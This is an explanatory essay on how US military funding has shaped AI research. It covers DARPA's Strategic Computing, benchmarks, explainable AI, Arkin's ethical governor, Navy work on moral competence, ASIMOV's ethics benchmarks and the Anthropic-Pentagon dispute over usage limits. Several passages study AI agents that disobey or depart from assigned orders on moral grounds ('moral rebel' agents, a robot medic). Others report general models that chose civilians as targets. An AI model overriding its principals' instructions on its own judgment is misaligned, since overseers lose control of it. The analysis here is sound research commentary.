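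The programme was budgeted entirely as applied research. The following figures give federal funding for AI research in millions of dollars and are derived from tables in the National Research Council's history.

| | 1984 | 1986 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 44.1 | 81.5 | 86.0 |
| Applied research outside Strategic Computing | 12.5 | 54.5 | 73.0 |
| Strategic Computing | 49.0 | 116.0 | 115.0 |
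| Total | 105.6 | 252.0 | 274.0 |

Applied research rose from 58 to 69 per cent of the total. The recipients also changed, with about 60 per cent of the programme's funds going to industry. More than 20 of its 30 main contractors in software or AI were established defence companies.

But funding for basic research almost doubled over the same period, so Strategic Computing evidently didn't replace it. Funding for applied research outside the programme grew almost sixfold, which suggests that something besides Strategic Computing was also moving AI towards applications. Companies had become excited about expert systems, and politicians were worried about competition from Japan. The budget categories are also a little arbitrary, and an official who wanted support for a project had an incentive to put it in the more popular one.

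Contractors struggled to meet the programme's milestones because the AI often didn't work well enough or was hard to fit into larger systems. Firms that made specialised computers for AI had benefited from the boom, but cheaper general-purpose workstations soon destroyed their market. DARPA could pay for more work on these applications, but it couldn't make the technology ready on schedule or keep companies interested.

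It is hard to judge how much credit or blame individual managers deserve. *Computer technology*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology* of Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of the programme, notes that the book focuses more on individuals than on institutions or policies. Roland and Shiman named their first three chapters after DARPA managers. Managers had a lot of freedom at DARPA, but a history built around them will tend to make them look decisive.

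### Benchmarks in language research

When large-scale funding resumed in 1984, speech researchers and DARPA managers avoided another argument over testing by agreeing on the evaluation methods in advance. DARPA and the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, held annual tests, and groups from around the world joined, including AT&T and Cambridge University. Successful techniques spread quickly because everyone could see which ones worked. The National Research Council adds that the tests may have narrowed the range of approaches people tried.

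Many older researchers remember a similar change in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews of about an hour each with 26 researchers in the field. Senior academics recalled a time of "patient money", when DARPA funded a few US institutions without requiring deliverables or a statement of work. Researchers showed each other small demonstrations and judged them by eye. By the early 2000s, benchmark scores had become the usual evidence of progress, and DARPA had made measured results a key condition of its funding.

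One interviewee credited the change to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001 and expected teams to report their scores every year. Tether may well have tightened the requirements, but he can't have started the trend, since the annual speech tests began long before he became director. Other interviewees credited earlier DARPA managers.

Researchers disagreed sharply about whether DARPA's shift to benchmarks was good. Some regretted that the agency had stopped funding strange ideas that might lead to a breakthrough, and thought benchmarks had deprived approaches that didn't score well immediately of funding. Others said that benchmarks brought people together and helped the field abandon elegant methods that didn't work.

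The history of neural networks gives some support to both sides. They were out of favour in language research for years, partly because they did worse on the tests of the time. But a benchmark also helped bring them back in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

The growth of the field would probably have encouraged benchmarks even without DARPA. The number of people publishing in the main language-processing conferences and journals rose from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022. In a small community, people can judge work by knowing who did it, but thousands of strangers need some other way to compare results. Statistical methods also encouraged benchmarks, because people can tune them against a score.

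The interviews are also limited as evidence about DARPA. They record memories of events up to four decades old, mostly from researchers at North American institutions who succeeded and stayed in the field. Anyone who left because DARPA stopped funding their approach is unlikely to have been interviewed. Widder and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the interview study, later cited it as showing that the Pentagon's move to benchmarks "meaningfully affected" the field. The study describes DARPA as only part of the cause.

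### Explainable AI

Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI), a programme DARPA launched in 2016, is the closest of these cases to safety research. Many AI systems based on neural networks give answers without reasons a person can follow. According to *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019), DARPA wanted methods that explained individual decisions while remaining accurate. It also wanted users to understand a system's strengths and weaknesses, predict its behaviour and perhaps correct its mistakes. The aim was for people to trust a system appropriately, which includes distrusting it when it is likely to be wrong.

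*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists three approaches to explainable AI that DARPA proposed: deep explanation, interpretable models and model induction. Deep explanation changes how a neural network learns so that it also learns features that help explain its answers. Interpretable models have structures that people can follow directly. In model induction, researchers treat the system as a black box and build a simpler model that imitates its behaviour.

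*Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) reports that much of the work focused on explaining particular decisions after a neural network had made them. Such explanations are convenient because they don't require replacing the network, but they're less reassuring for safety because a plausible explanation may not describe how the network actually reached its decision.

Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), one of the teams, reported in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that many systems trained by trial and error looked very capable but were extremely brittle and hard to explain. Users also formed wildly mistaken ideas about how AI systems worked, and these ideas were often hard to correct. These findings are valuable for safety, but they were rather unwelcome for a sponsor that hoped explanations would help people use AI. The team published them anyway,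 so DARPA could set this agenda without suppressing bad news.

DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) programme seems to have made the subject much more popular. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy* cites an earlier survey by Adadi and Berrada, who thought the term XAI caught on after DARPA published a paper about the programme. *Explainable AI (XAI) for PHM of Industrial Asset* (2021), a review of AI for monitoring machinery, describes a rise in online searches for "Explainable AI" since 2016 and a growing number of publications. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) calls for researchers to move past the approach, but still cites DARPA's retrospective on the programme.

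Research on explainable AI began before DARPA's programme. *XAI for Cybersecurity* (2022) traces the term "explainable AI" to 2004, when Van Lent and colleagues used it for software that explained the behaviour of computer-controlled characters in simulation games. Researchers had studied explanations in expert systems long before that. A team at Stanford wrote a program to show doctors the reasoning behind MYCIN, an expert system for diagnosing blood infections. DARPA's programme paid for a review of earlier research, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), which has a bibliography of about 60 pages.

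Other events around 2016 could also explain much of the rising interest in explainable AI (XAI). Neural networks had become far more capable and were spreading into medicine, finance and hiring, where people wanted reasons for decisions. Lawyers and computer scientists were debating whether European data protection law gave people a "right of explanation". In 2017, China announced a national AI plan that promoted research on explanation. DARPA may have given existing interests a name and a budget, and some researchers may just have started calling their existing work XAI.

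DARPA's choice of audience is better evidence of its influence. Its goals concerned the "end user" of a system, who in a military setting is usually an analyst, pilot or commander. The European debate was about the person affected by a decision, such as someone refused a loan. The two groups need different explanations. An analyst wants to know whether to believe that a vehicle is a tank. If it turns out to be a family car, the driver would want to know why the system made the mistake and who was responsible. A researcher can study both, but DARPA designed its programme around the analyst.

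### How researchers influence sponsors

Licklider presented Project MAC to the military as a command-and-control programme, but he wanted a new way of using computers. Like many ARPA managers in the 1960s and 1970s, he had been a researcher before he joined the agency. These managers often came from universities for about two years, and they used ARPA's money to pursue ideas they already cared about. Ivan Sutherland, who succeeded Licklider, said that good research "comes from the researchers themselves". In these cases, researchers' ambitions shaped the military's plans at least as much as the other way round.

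Widder and colleagues call this two-way relationship "mutual enlistment". They found that techniques tended to appear in Pentagon calls shortly after they became prominent in academic research. Revisions to the 2013 call for a social science programme replaced "belief formation" with "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm then in fashion.

The Pentagon's basic-research programmes appear to have followed researchers and companies in adopting deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, which was the biggest change in modern AI. In 2017 and 2018, some Pentagon calls for research proposals dismissed deep learning as too fragile for military use, and several prohibited applicants from using it. The rest of the field adopted it anyway. From about 2020, Pentagon officials described AI based on deep learning as inevitable, though they still listed many of the same weaknesses.

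Researchers can also relabel work they already planned, which protects their original interests for a while but may not do so for a whole career. Suppose a computer scientist studies how to tell when software is unsure about a medical scan. She rewrites her proposal to mention drone images, wins a Pentagon award and carries on with the same mathematics. But she then needs drone images for her tests, her students learn to work with them, and the programme manager introduces her to a company that makes drones. When the award ends, the easiest proposal to write is another one about drones.

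### The missing comparison

Measuring how much a sponsor changed a field requires knowing what researchers would have done without the money. No one can observe that directly for ARPA in the 1960s, but some comparisons would help.

The most convincing evidence of a sponsor's influence would come from comparing teams that narrowly won an award with similar teams that narrowly missed one. If explanation research made up 60 per cent of the winners' papers four years later and 45 per cent of the other teams' papers, the comparison would suggest that the award accounted for about 15 percentage points, and that the winners would have done most of their explanation research anyway. Looking only at the winners could lead someone to credit DARPA with all of it.

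Even this comparison would miss part of the effect. Some losing teams may have taken up explanation research in order to apply, or because DARPA had made it fashionable. An investigator would also have to look at what the winning and losing teams published before DARPA announced the programme, and at similar researchers who never applied. To do all this, outsiders would need confidential access to rejected proposals and officials' reasons for rejecting them.

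Sudden changes in funding offer another way to test sponsors' influence on research. The Mansfield Amendment came from a political dispute rather than a discovery about AI, so someone could compare university departments that relied heavily on Pentagon money with those that didn't, before and after 1969. If both groups changed their research topics in the same way, the amendment probably had little effect. The NSF's takeover of some programmes would complicate the comparison, because a department could lose its military sponsor but keep its project.

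Dates could also help show whether the Pentagon leads or follows the field. If papers on a subject usually increase before the Pentagon mentions it in a call for proposals, the Pentagon is probably following. If they increase only afterwards, and mostly among researchers with Pentagon awards, it is more likely to be leading. The 7,187 documents that Widder and colleagues collected would be a good place to start, once someone has matched them with awards and publications. Dates alone wouldn't settle the question, because programme managers talk to researchers before they write a call.

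Good comparison groups for judging the influence of military funding are scarce. The National Research Council reports that federal agencies have supplied the vast majority of money for university computing research in the United States, and Carnegie Mellon gets 42 per cent of its research funding from the Pentagon, according to Widder and colleagues. Researchers in other countries are an imperfect substitute because they read the same papers and compete on the same benchmarks as American researchers.

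The history may also be a poor guide to the Pentagon's influence today. From the 1960s to the 1990s, DARPA provided most of the country's support for AI research, and Licklider's office could build up a university department. Companies now pay for the largest models, and no DARPA programme is likely to redirect those companies. But university safety groups have far less money, and an award on AI Forge's terms could easily decide what one of them studies next.

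## Military projects on machines that reason about ethics

Over the past twenty years, the US military has also paid for attempts to build ethics into machines, or at least to measure how ethically they behave. The Army funded software that blocks a robot's unlawful attacks. The Navy funded research on what a robot would need in order to tell right from wrong. DARPA is paying for tests that would grade autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once a person switches them on. The three projects differ considerably in what counts as ethical and who decides.

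### The Army's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the ethical governor with funding from the Army Research Office. In 2008 he told The New York Times that his research hypothesis was that "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can". He made the full case in his 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. The idea has some appeal because soldiers sometimes kill out of fear or revenge, which machines don't feel. American officials still make a version of this argument. At UN talks in 2026, one of them argued against a restrictive global standard partly because human judgement in war is "often flawed", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon*.

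The governor is one of four parts in Arkin's design and makes the last check before the robot fires. Arkin named it after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a set of slides for a university course (Briggs, 2010), lists the other parts as ethical behaviour control, an ethical adapter and a responsibility advisor. Roughly, these limit the attacks the robot proposes, correct its behaviour after a mistake, and tell the operator what he or she is taking responsibility for.

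The governor works from a list of rules, each either a prohibition or an obligation. Rules from the laws of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them requires two-key permission. Rules of engagement, which commanders issue for a particular mission, go into short-term memory. Every rule has a description for people to read and a logical form for the machine. The rule protecting cultural property, for example, forbids an attack if the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

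When the robot's control software proposes an attack, the governor does the following.

1. It checks every active prohibition. If any of them applies, the robot doesn't fire.
2. It looks for an obligation, such as a rule that the robot must attack enemy convoys. If it finds none, the robot doesn't fire, even though nothing forbids the attack.
3. If an obligation applies, it searches through the available weapons and release points for a combination that should destroy the target with the least harm to bystanders and buildings.
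4. It compares the expected harm with the importance of the target on a scale from 1 to 5. For a target at level 1 it accepts no harm to civilians or their property, at level 2 a low amount, and at level 5 even a high amount.

The second step is the most cautious part of the design, because it requires the robot to have a reason to attack as well as no reason not to. The last step involves the hardest moral judgement, and Arkin's team called the values in it purely hypothetical.

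The team tested the governor on a simulated drone whose control software tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside an area where it had permission to attack. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected a release point for a 500-pound bomb because the blast would damage the hospital, but allowed the attack from another point that would spare both buildings and might kill the people in the taxi.

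Anyone can trace these decisions to a rule, which is an advantage over a neural network. But a rule can be narrow. In the funeral example, the governor prohibited an attack on the soldiers because of where they were standing. That prohibition wouldn't have applied if they had held the same funeral in an open field.

In Arkin's project, "ethics" meant obeying the laws of war and the rules of engagement. States had written the laws, commanders would write the rules of engagement, and Arkin's team decided how to translate both into logic. The team built a working prototype and demonstrated it in a simulator. This work showed that software can apply such rules to the facts it is given, which is probably the easier part of the problem.

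Getting the facts right is harder than encoding the rules. A rule against shooting someone who is surrendering is easy to write, but it does nothing if the robot fails to recognise the surrender. Arkin's team described it as a "major assumption" that a robot could accurately tell combatants from civilians, and know how certain it was, in the confusion of battle. Critics of autonomous weapons also focus on this problem. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) doesn't discuss Arkin's governor, but repeats the organisation's long-standing view that such weapons would struggle to distinguish civilians and can't understand subtle clues to people's intentions.

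Some recent evidence supports this worry. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that leading AI models, when asked to find targets in drone and satellite images, usually complied and often chose civilians. These were general-purpose models, so the result doesn't measure how well a purpose-built military system would perform, but it suggests that Arkin's assumption is still a large one seventeen years later.

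The operator also has a lot of control over the governor. Each rule has a switch that shows whether it is active, used partly for operator overrides. A target's importance also comes from the mission. A commander who rated every target at level 5 would leave the prohibitions in place but remove most of the protection that comes from weighing civilian harm against the target's value.

### The Navy's moral-competence project

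In 2014 the Office of Naval Research began funding a project that started with what people expect of one another, whereas Arkin had taken his ethics from written rules. *Teaching robots right from wrong* (2014) announced the project as a partnership of Tufts University, Brown University and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, and Tufts's *Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots* adds Georgetown and Yale. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts, led the work and defined moral competence roughly as the ability to learn, reason with, act on and talk about the "laws and societal conventions on which humans tend to agree".

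Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown, first set out to model moral competence in humans. He told Brown University (2014) that if robots are going to interact with people and make more decisions, "keeping robots amoral would simply be unethical". In the framework that Malle and Scheutz (2014), in *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, proposed, moral competence has four parts:

- norms, and the language and concepts for discussing them
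- moral thought and feeling
- moral decisions and actions
- moral communication.

The fourth part has no close equivalent in the governor, which can report the rule that stopped an attack but can't discuss whether the rule was a good one. Malle and Scheutz listed abilities that ordinary people expect of each other and would expect, in part, of robots. They said they weren't trying to establish what "true" moral competence is.

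The researchers defined "ethics" and based the definition on ordinary expectations, but the Navy's influence is hard to separate from theirs. Rensselaer's *Teaching robots right from wrong* names Paul Bello as the Navy official in charge of the award. Bello had written papers on moral machines with Selmer Bringsjord, one of the project's leaders, so the sponsor and the researchers probably agreed on much of the agenda before the project was funded.

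Big Think describes an example from the project. A robot medic has orders to take urgently needed medicine to a field hospital, and on the way it meets a Marine with a broken leg. The project was trying to solve problems like whether the robot should stop.

Scheutz and Gordon Briggs, who had made the slides on Arkin's design, proposed five tests for a robot to run before it accepts a command. According to *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026), the robot checks whether it knows how to do the task, is physically able to do it, can do it right now, is obliged to do it by its social role, and would violate any norm by doing it. Suppose the Marine tells the robot to splint his leg. The robot knows how and has the equipment. It could stop, but only by delaying the delivery. Helping the wounded is its job, and no norm forbids it. The tests cover the right considerations but don't settle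 whether the robot should stop, because both tasks are good and it has time for only one.

Rensselaer's group worked on formal logics in which programmers can state moral obligations precisely enough for a computer to draw conclusions from them. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021) acknowledges the Navy's six-year grant for this work and proposes a civilian use for machines that reason about ethics. The project's results were mostly academic. It produced theories, logics and robot software but no product for the fleet, which is normal for a basic-research grant. The project's definition is weak because it relies on "conventions on which humans tend to agree", which cover everyday life much better than war, where the two sides may agree on very little.

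Navy researchers have since taken the study of disobedience further. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026), co-written by David Aha of the Naval Research Laboratory, studies software agents that depart from an assigned task when they have a moral justification. The researchers compare an agent that ignores moral obligations with four that don't. A utilitarian agent pursues the best outcome, a deontic agent enforces moral rules, and a third combines the two. The fourth, which they call dutiful, also tries to preserve its commitment to the original task. A dutiful medic would presumably treat the Marine and then go on to the hospital. The researchers found that the last two agents behaved very differently, although they share the same moral theories, so the weight an agent gives to its unfinished task matters a great deal.

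Military funding for a robot medic that would stop to help a wounded Marine is a partial exception to the rule that a military won't pay for machines that refuse orders. The robot would disobey its literal order, but its commander would probably approve.

### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

DARPA's ASIMOV program, named after Isaac Asimov, who invented the Three Laws of Robotics, funds tests but not weapons or the algorithms that control them. DARPA's solicitation, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), requires each team to build a benchmark that measures how ethically difficult a situation is and how well a given autonomous system behaves in it.

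DARPA chose autonomous weapons as the subject because it considers them the most demanding case. The scenarios involve finding targets on the ground, and the benchmark has to cover decisions up to and including the decision to attack. Teams have to build a simulator with artificial camera, laser and radar data, then test existing algorithms in it. Testers must be able to see the steps in an algorithm's decision as well as the result. This requirement is valuable for safety because a drone can avoid a school by luck, and testers couldn't tell that from the result alone.

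The benchmark starts from the Pentagon's five principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Teams break each principle down into attributes, the attributes into behaviours, and the behaviours into observables, which are things a computer can record. In DARPA's example, one attribute of a governable system is that it fulfils its intended function, and a matching behaviour is that it can detect and avoid unintended consequences. A team might then record whether a drone breaks off an attack when a bus enters the blast area.

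The results become readiness levels, similar to a scale from the 1970s that engineers use to describe how mature a technology is. Each team proposes how many levels there should be and what a system must do to reach them. A weapon might reach level 5 for "responsible" and level 8 for "equitable".

Some of the principles fit this treatment badly. DARPA's example for "equitable" is that developers took deliberate steps to minimise bias, and its example for "traceable" is that they used transparent methods. Both describe how developers worked, which a simulated battle cannot reveal. The categories also overlap, since DARPA illustrates "reliable" with the ability to shut down a misbehaving system, which the official definitions put under "governable".

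### Two phases and an advisory group

The programme has two 12-month phases, the second optional. In the first, each team shows that its approach is feasible. It presents an initial design by month 6, and a requirements document, a final design and its scores on DARPA's measures by month 11. DARPA may then drop teams or reduce their work. In the second phase, the team refines the benchmark on harder scenarios, such as an enemy who fakes a surrender or a target next to civilians, and the government may collect real sensor data to check the simulator. Deadlines again fall in months 6 and 11, with monthly reports and quarterly reviews throughout.

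DARPA also planned to separately recruit a group on ethical, legal and societal implications to advise the teams, comment on how they turn military values into measurements, and review the results "from a human vantage point". DARPA reviews the group's input, but the solicitation gives the group no power to reject a benchmark or stop a team. Government testers evaluate the benchmarks, and DARPA uses the scores to judge whether a team deserves further funding. The group has somewhat more influence over one of the three measures, because DARPA wanted its agreement and that of military operators on how to calculate it.

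An advisory group can still be useful, because a team would find it awkward to ignore a written objection that its benchmark gives no weight to civilians. But the team might put its numerical targets first, since its funding depends on them and the advisory group has no such target of its own.

### Coverage, repeatability and compactness

DARPA's three measures evaluate the benchmark itself, before anyone relies on it to grade a weapon. The solicitation works an example of each.

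| Measure | DARPA's example | Result | Phase 1 target | Phase 2 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Measures 800 of 1,000 scenarios | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Gives the same scores in 30 of 50 similar scenarios | 60% | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | Needs 40 of the original 100 inputs | 2.5 | None | Not yet set |

Coverage is the share of scenarios that the benchmark can handle. The team in the example just meets the first target and would have to handle another 150 scenarios to meet the second. Repeatability measures whether the benchmark gives the same answer when something minor changes, such as a switch from an infrared camera to radar. The team falls short on this measure, which requires 34 matching results out of 50 in the first phase and 48 in the second. DARPA does not explain why it chose 68 and 95 per cent, though these are about the shares of a normal distribution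 that lie within one and two standard deviations of the average.

Compactness is the number of inputs the full benchmark needs divided by the number needed by a smaller version that keeps 90 per cent of the first phase's coverage and meets the second phase's repeatability target. A compact benchmark costs less to run, and testers are more likely to use it.

A benchmark could have all of these sensible properties and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a team grades every attack by the distance between the target and the nearest protected building. Its benchmark produces a grade in 970 of 1,000 scenarios, gives the same grade in 49 of 50 similar ones, and needs only 4 of 100 inputs, for a compactness of 25. On a generous reading of DARPA's definitions, it beats every performance target, but it would also give a top grade to a drone that killed a surrendering soldier in a field far from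 any protected building.

It is unclear whether DARPA would catch this, because its solicitation is ambiguous about whether a benchmark has to be correct. To count towards coverage, a benchmark must measure a scenario "correctly, or without outputting an error", which are two very different standards. DARPA also defines repeatability as how often the benchmark returns the *correct* level, but its example counts how often the benchmark returns the *same* scores. If the benchmark has to be correct, someone must know the right answers in advance, and the solicitation has the team itself propose these answers, which it calls ground truth. Government testers do judge whether a benchmark's coverage is acceptable, and the ethics group may object, so a benchmark as crude as the one above would probably be rejected, but one with a subtler mistake might be accepted.

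Repeatability also requires that small changes not affect the score. This is right for a change of sensor, but if two scenes differ only by a raised hand, a good benchmark should give them very different scores.

Compactness carries a similar risk. An input that detects a white flag might affect only 5 scenarios in 1,000, so a team that wants a smaller benchmark has a reason to drop it. With first-phase coverage of 800 scenarios, a team could lose 80 of them and still pass the compactness test. DARPA's table also sets a target of 95 per cent coverage for the second phase, which would prevent this, but it is unclear from the solicitation whether that target applies to the smaller version or only to the full one.

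As a fourth measure, DARPA could ask an independent panel, including military lawyers and people from places where such weapons might be used, to rank some attacks that the teams had never seen, and then check how often the benchmark's scores matched the panel's rankings. The panel's members would disagree in some cases, and those disagreements would show where a confident score from the benchmark is not justified.

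### The commander's intent

In the solicitation, DARPA calls adherence to the commander's intent "a key facet" of ASIMOV. Commander's intent is what a commander wants an operation to achieve, and subordinates use it to decide what to do when the plan no longer fits. DARPA lists it among the things a benchmark might observe when a weapon decides whether to attack, along with the rules of engagement, lists of protected sites and estimates of civilian harm. DARPA justifies the emphasis partly by saying that earlier programmes performed better when they built in military values.

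There is also an ethical case for making weapons follow their commanders' intent, because a weapon that ignores its commander is dangerous to everyone and a commander can't take responsibility for an unintended attack. However, the benchmark evaluates the weapon and largely takes the commander's wishes as given. DARPA's "military operational values" are the principles that guide military personnel in operations, so the standard comes from the institution that will use the weapon. International law limits those values, and the second phase can include orders that create ethical dilemmas within the law. Even so, a weapon could score well by carrying out a lawful but callous order.

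Another project, at the US Military Academy at West Point, grades the person instead of the machine. DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) describes training software in which cadets decide how to use autonomous weapons in a simulated operation and then receive an ethical score. Boston Graf, the cadet who leads the project, said the aim was to make sure that "commanders are able to be moral agents when using these things". This kind of test covers the person's decisions, which ASIMOV largely leaves out, but it has the same problem of deciding what deserves a high score.

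The official standard is also changing. The solicitation relies on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which DARPA counted among guidelines that "leave no room for error". According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, the directive doesn't prohibit such weapons but requires that they allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch reported that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 apparently removed that requirement. By the summer, the Pentagon was rewriting the policy, and The Cipher Brief quoted Emil Michael, a senior official, as expecting more frequent changes in future. If a benchmark follows the policy, a policy change could move a weapon up a level even if its software stayed the same.

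### Who does the work and who may read it

DARPA (2024) announced seven contractors that December: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales in Australia. Lockheed Martin, RTX and Saab make weapons, so they know how these systems work, but they also have a commercial interest in a benchmark that their products can pass. Having seven teams with different approaches should limit any one team's influence.

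Few of the contract values are public. Kitware (2024), a software company, reported a contract worth $3.9 million. *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024), in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory's munitions directorate awarded CoVar an $8 million contract on DARPA's behalf. The Australian team is working with Arizona State University and includes lawyers and psychologists as well as engineers. Its leader, Deane-Peter Baker, complained in Arizona State University's *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* that international discussion of ethics and autonomous weapons had so far been too general. Duality AI (2025) supplies its simulator to both CoVar and Kitware, which makes their results easier to compare, but an unrealistic feature of the simulator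 could mislead both teams.

In the solicitation, DARPA said that teams would probably need its permission before publishing "any information or results", since the work either wouldn't qualify as fundamental research or might reveal how well military systems perform. Eleven months later, DARPA promised that the work "will be public" and said it intended to open the eventual tools to the world. The two statements are compatible if DARPA gives permission freely, but it keeps the right to refuse.

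T. J. Klausutis, the programme manager, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible," and called the project "wildly aspirational".

### Results so far

If both phases ran on schedule, ASIMOV should have finished around the autumn of 2026. In January of that year, DARPA's *ASIMOV* web page described the programme's aims but listed no results and no teams for the second phase. Two papers by people on ASIMOV teams give some idea of the work, although neither mentions the programme.

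*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) addresses how to combine several ethical measurements into one score when a simulator runs too many scenarios for a person to judge each one. The researchers, who are from the University of New South Wales and acknowledge Pentagon funding, calculate the weights from how much each measurement varies. In their example, an autonomous weapon has average scores for force protection (the military advantage of attacking) of 15 in one scenario and 8 in another. Its scores for proportionality (how ethically acceptable the attack is) are 4 and 10. They try three ways of setting the weights.

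| Weighting method | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information content | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Difference from other measurements | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Difference from an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |

The first score in the top row, for instance, is 0.54 × 15 + 0.46 × 4 = 9.94. A higher score means the scenario is better suited to using the weapon. Two methods give the first scenario a higher score and the third gives the second a higher score, so the ethical ranking depends on the choice of formula.

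Akay and colleagues conclude that human judgement matters, and they assume that a person has already approved the measurements and will choose among the final options. But none of their formulas measures moral importance. The third gives proportionality a weight of 93 per cent because the simulation differed from what the expert expected, and it would do the same if the expert thought proportionality trivial. They also write that if casualties are high in every scenario, casualties should count for less because they don't help distinguish the options. That makes sense for choosing between options, but it is a poor way to decide whether any of them is acceptable. Although ASIMOV doesn't fund algorithms for weapons, they suggest that a weapon could use their method to decide whether to fire.

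The other paper, *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), describes a complete benchmark. The researchers acknowledge DARPA, and their institutions closely match those in the ASIMOV team that Kitware announced. They split the five principles into 43 attributes, 121 behaviours and 135 observables, then tested a simulated drone that searches for military equipment such as a mobile radar.

In REBAR's worked example, the "ethical difficulty" of recognising a vehicle depends on rain, fog, the drone's altitude and the time of day. These conditions affect how well the drone can see, but DARPA had asked for a test of how weapons reason about ethical situations rather than how well they detect objects. REBAR can separate the two by giving the drone perfect information about its surroundings, and it also varies the number of bystanders and their distance from the target. Still, a drone with a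 good camera could earn a high score for ethical difficulty.

Oddly, the drone's score for each attribute is the difficulty of the easiest check it passed. A separate confidence figure is the share of checks it passed. Diller and colleagues give an example with checks at difficulties of 30, 50 and 80.

| | Checks passed | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 30, 50 and 80 | 30 | 100% |
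| Run 2 | 50 and 80 | 50 | 67% |
| Average | | 40 | 83% |

In the second run the drone fails the easiest check, and its score goes up. If it had passed every check in both runs, it would have scored 30 instead of 40. The rule is meant to be cautious by not certifying a drone for conditions harder than the easiest ones in which it succeeded. The lower confidence does reveal the failure, but an official who compared two drones by score alone would pick the worse one.

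Across the benchmark's 215 simulated configurations, the drone was good at recognising vehicles and people, including civilians, and it usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders when it should have held back, even in easy conditions. Diller and colleagues conclude that it shouldn't operate where civilians are likely to be present. The paper was approved for public release, so the publication rules didn't suppress this unfavourable result, though the drone ran a simple demonstration program and no manufacturer's product was at stake.

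Critics of Arkin's governor worry that a machine won't recognise civilians, but this drone recognised them and still marked the targets. A rule like the governor's, checked before the drone marked each target, might well have stopped it.

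## When a developer's limits on use conflict with the Pentagon's terms

Before a research team starts work on a DARPA-funded project, it gives up control over how the government uses the results. But a company that sells the Pentagon access to a finished AI model has already paid for the development and owns the model, so it can attach conditions to the license, as software companies commonly do. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fell out over two such conditions. Their dispute shows which limits a military customer will accept from a supplier.

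### Buying a model instead of funding research

Unlike a research sponsor, the buyer of a model gets something that already exists and that the developer built mostly for other customers. But the buyer still depends on the developer's decisions after delivery, because developers keep replacing their models with better ones, and each new version behaves as the developer trained it to.

Several administrations tried to persuade developers of AI and other new technologies to bid for defence contracts, with mixed results, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. They succeeded with Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the company's two lawsuits in San Francisco, recounts the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024.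 The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded it a two-year prototype agreement, worth up to $200 million, to integrate AI across the department.

To limit harmful uses of its commercial models, Anthropic trains them to follow human values and intentions and runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Customers also promise, in a usage policy, not to use Claude for certain purposes. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a weaker safeguard that records a risk score for each request but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Lin found that the usage policy for military customers was "purely contractual". If an officer had broken it, Anthropic would have had no technical way to stop the officer and probably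 wouldn't have known.

### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic still allowed weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

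Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two limits. He argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. That objection could disappear as models improve, and the Pentagon's own testers could check Claude's reliability. His objection to surveillance was partly technical too, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also thought AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

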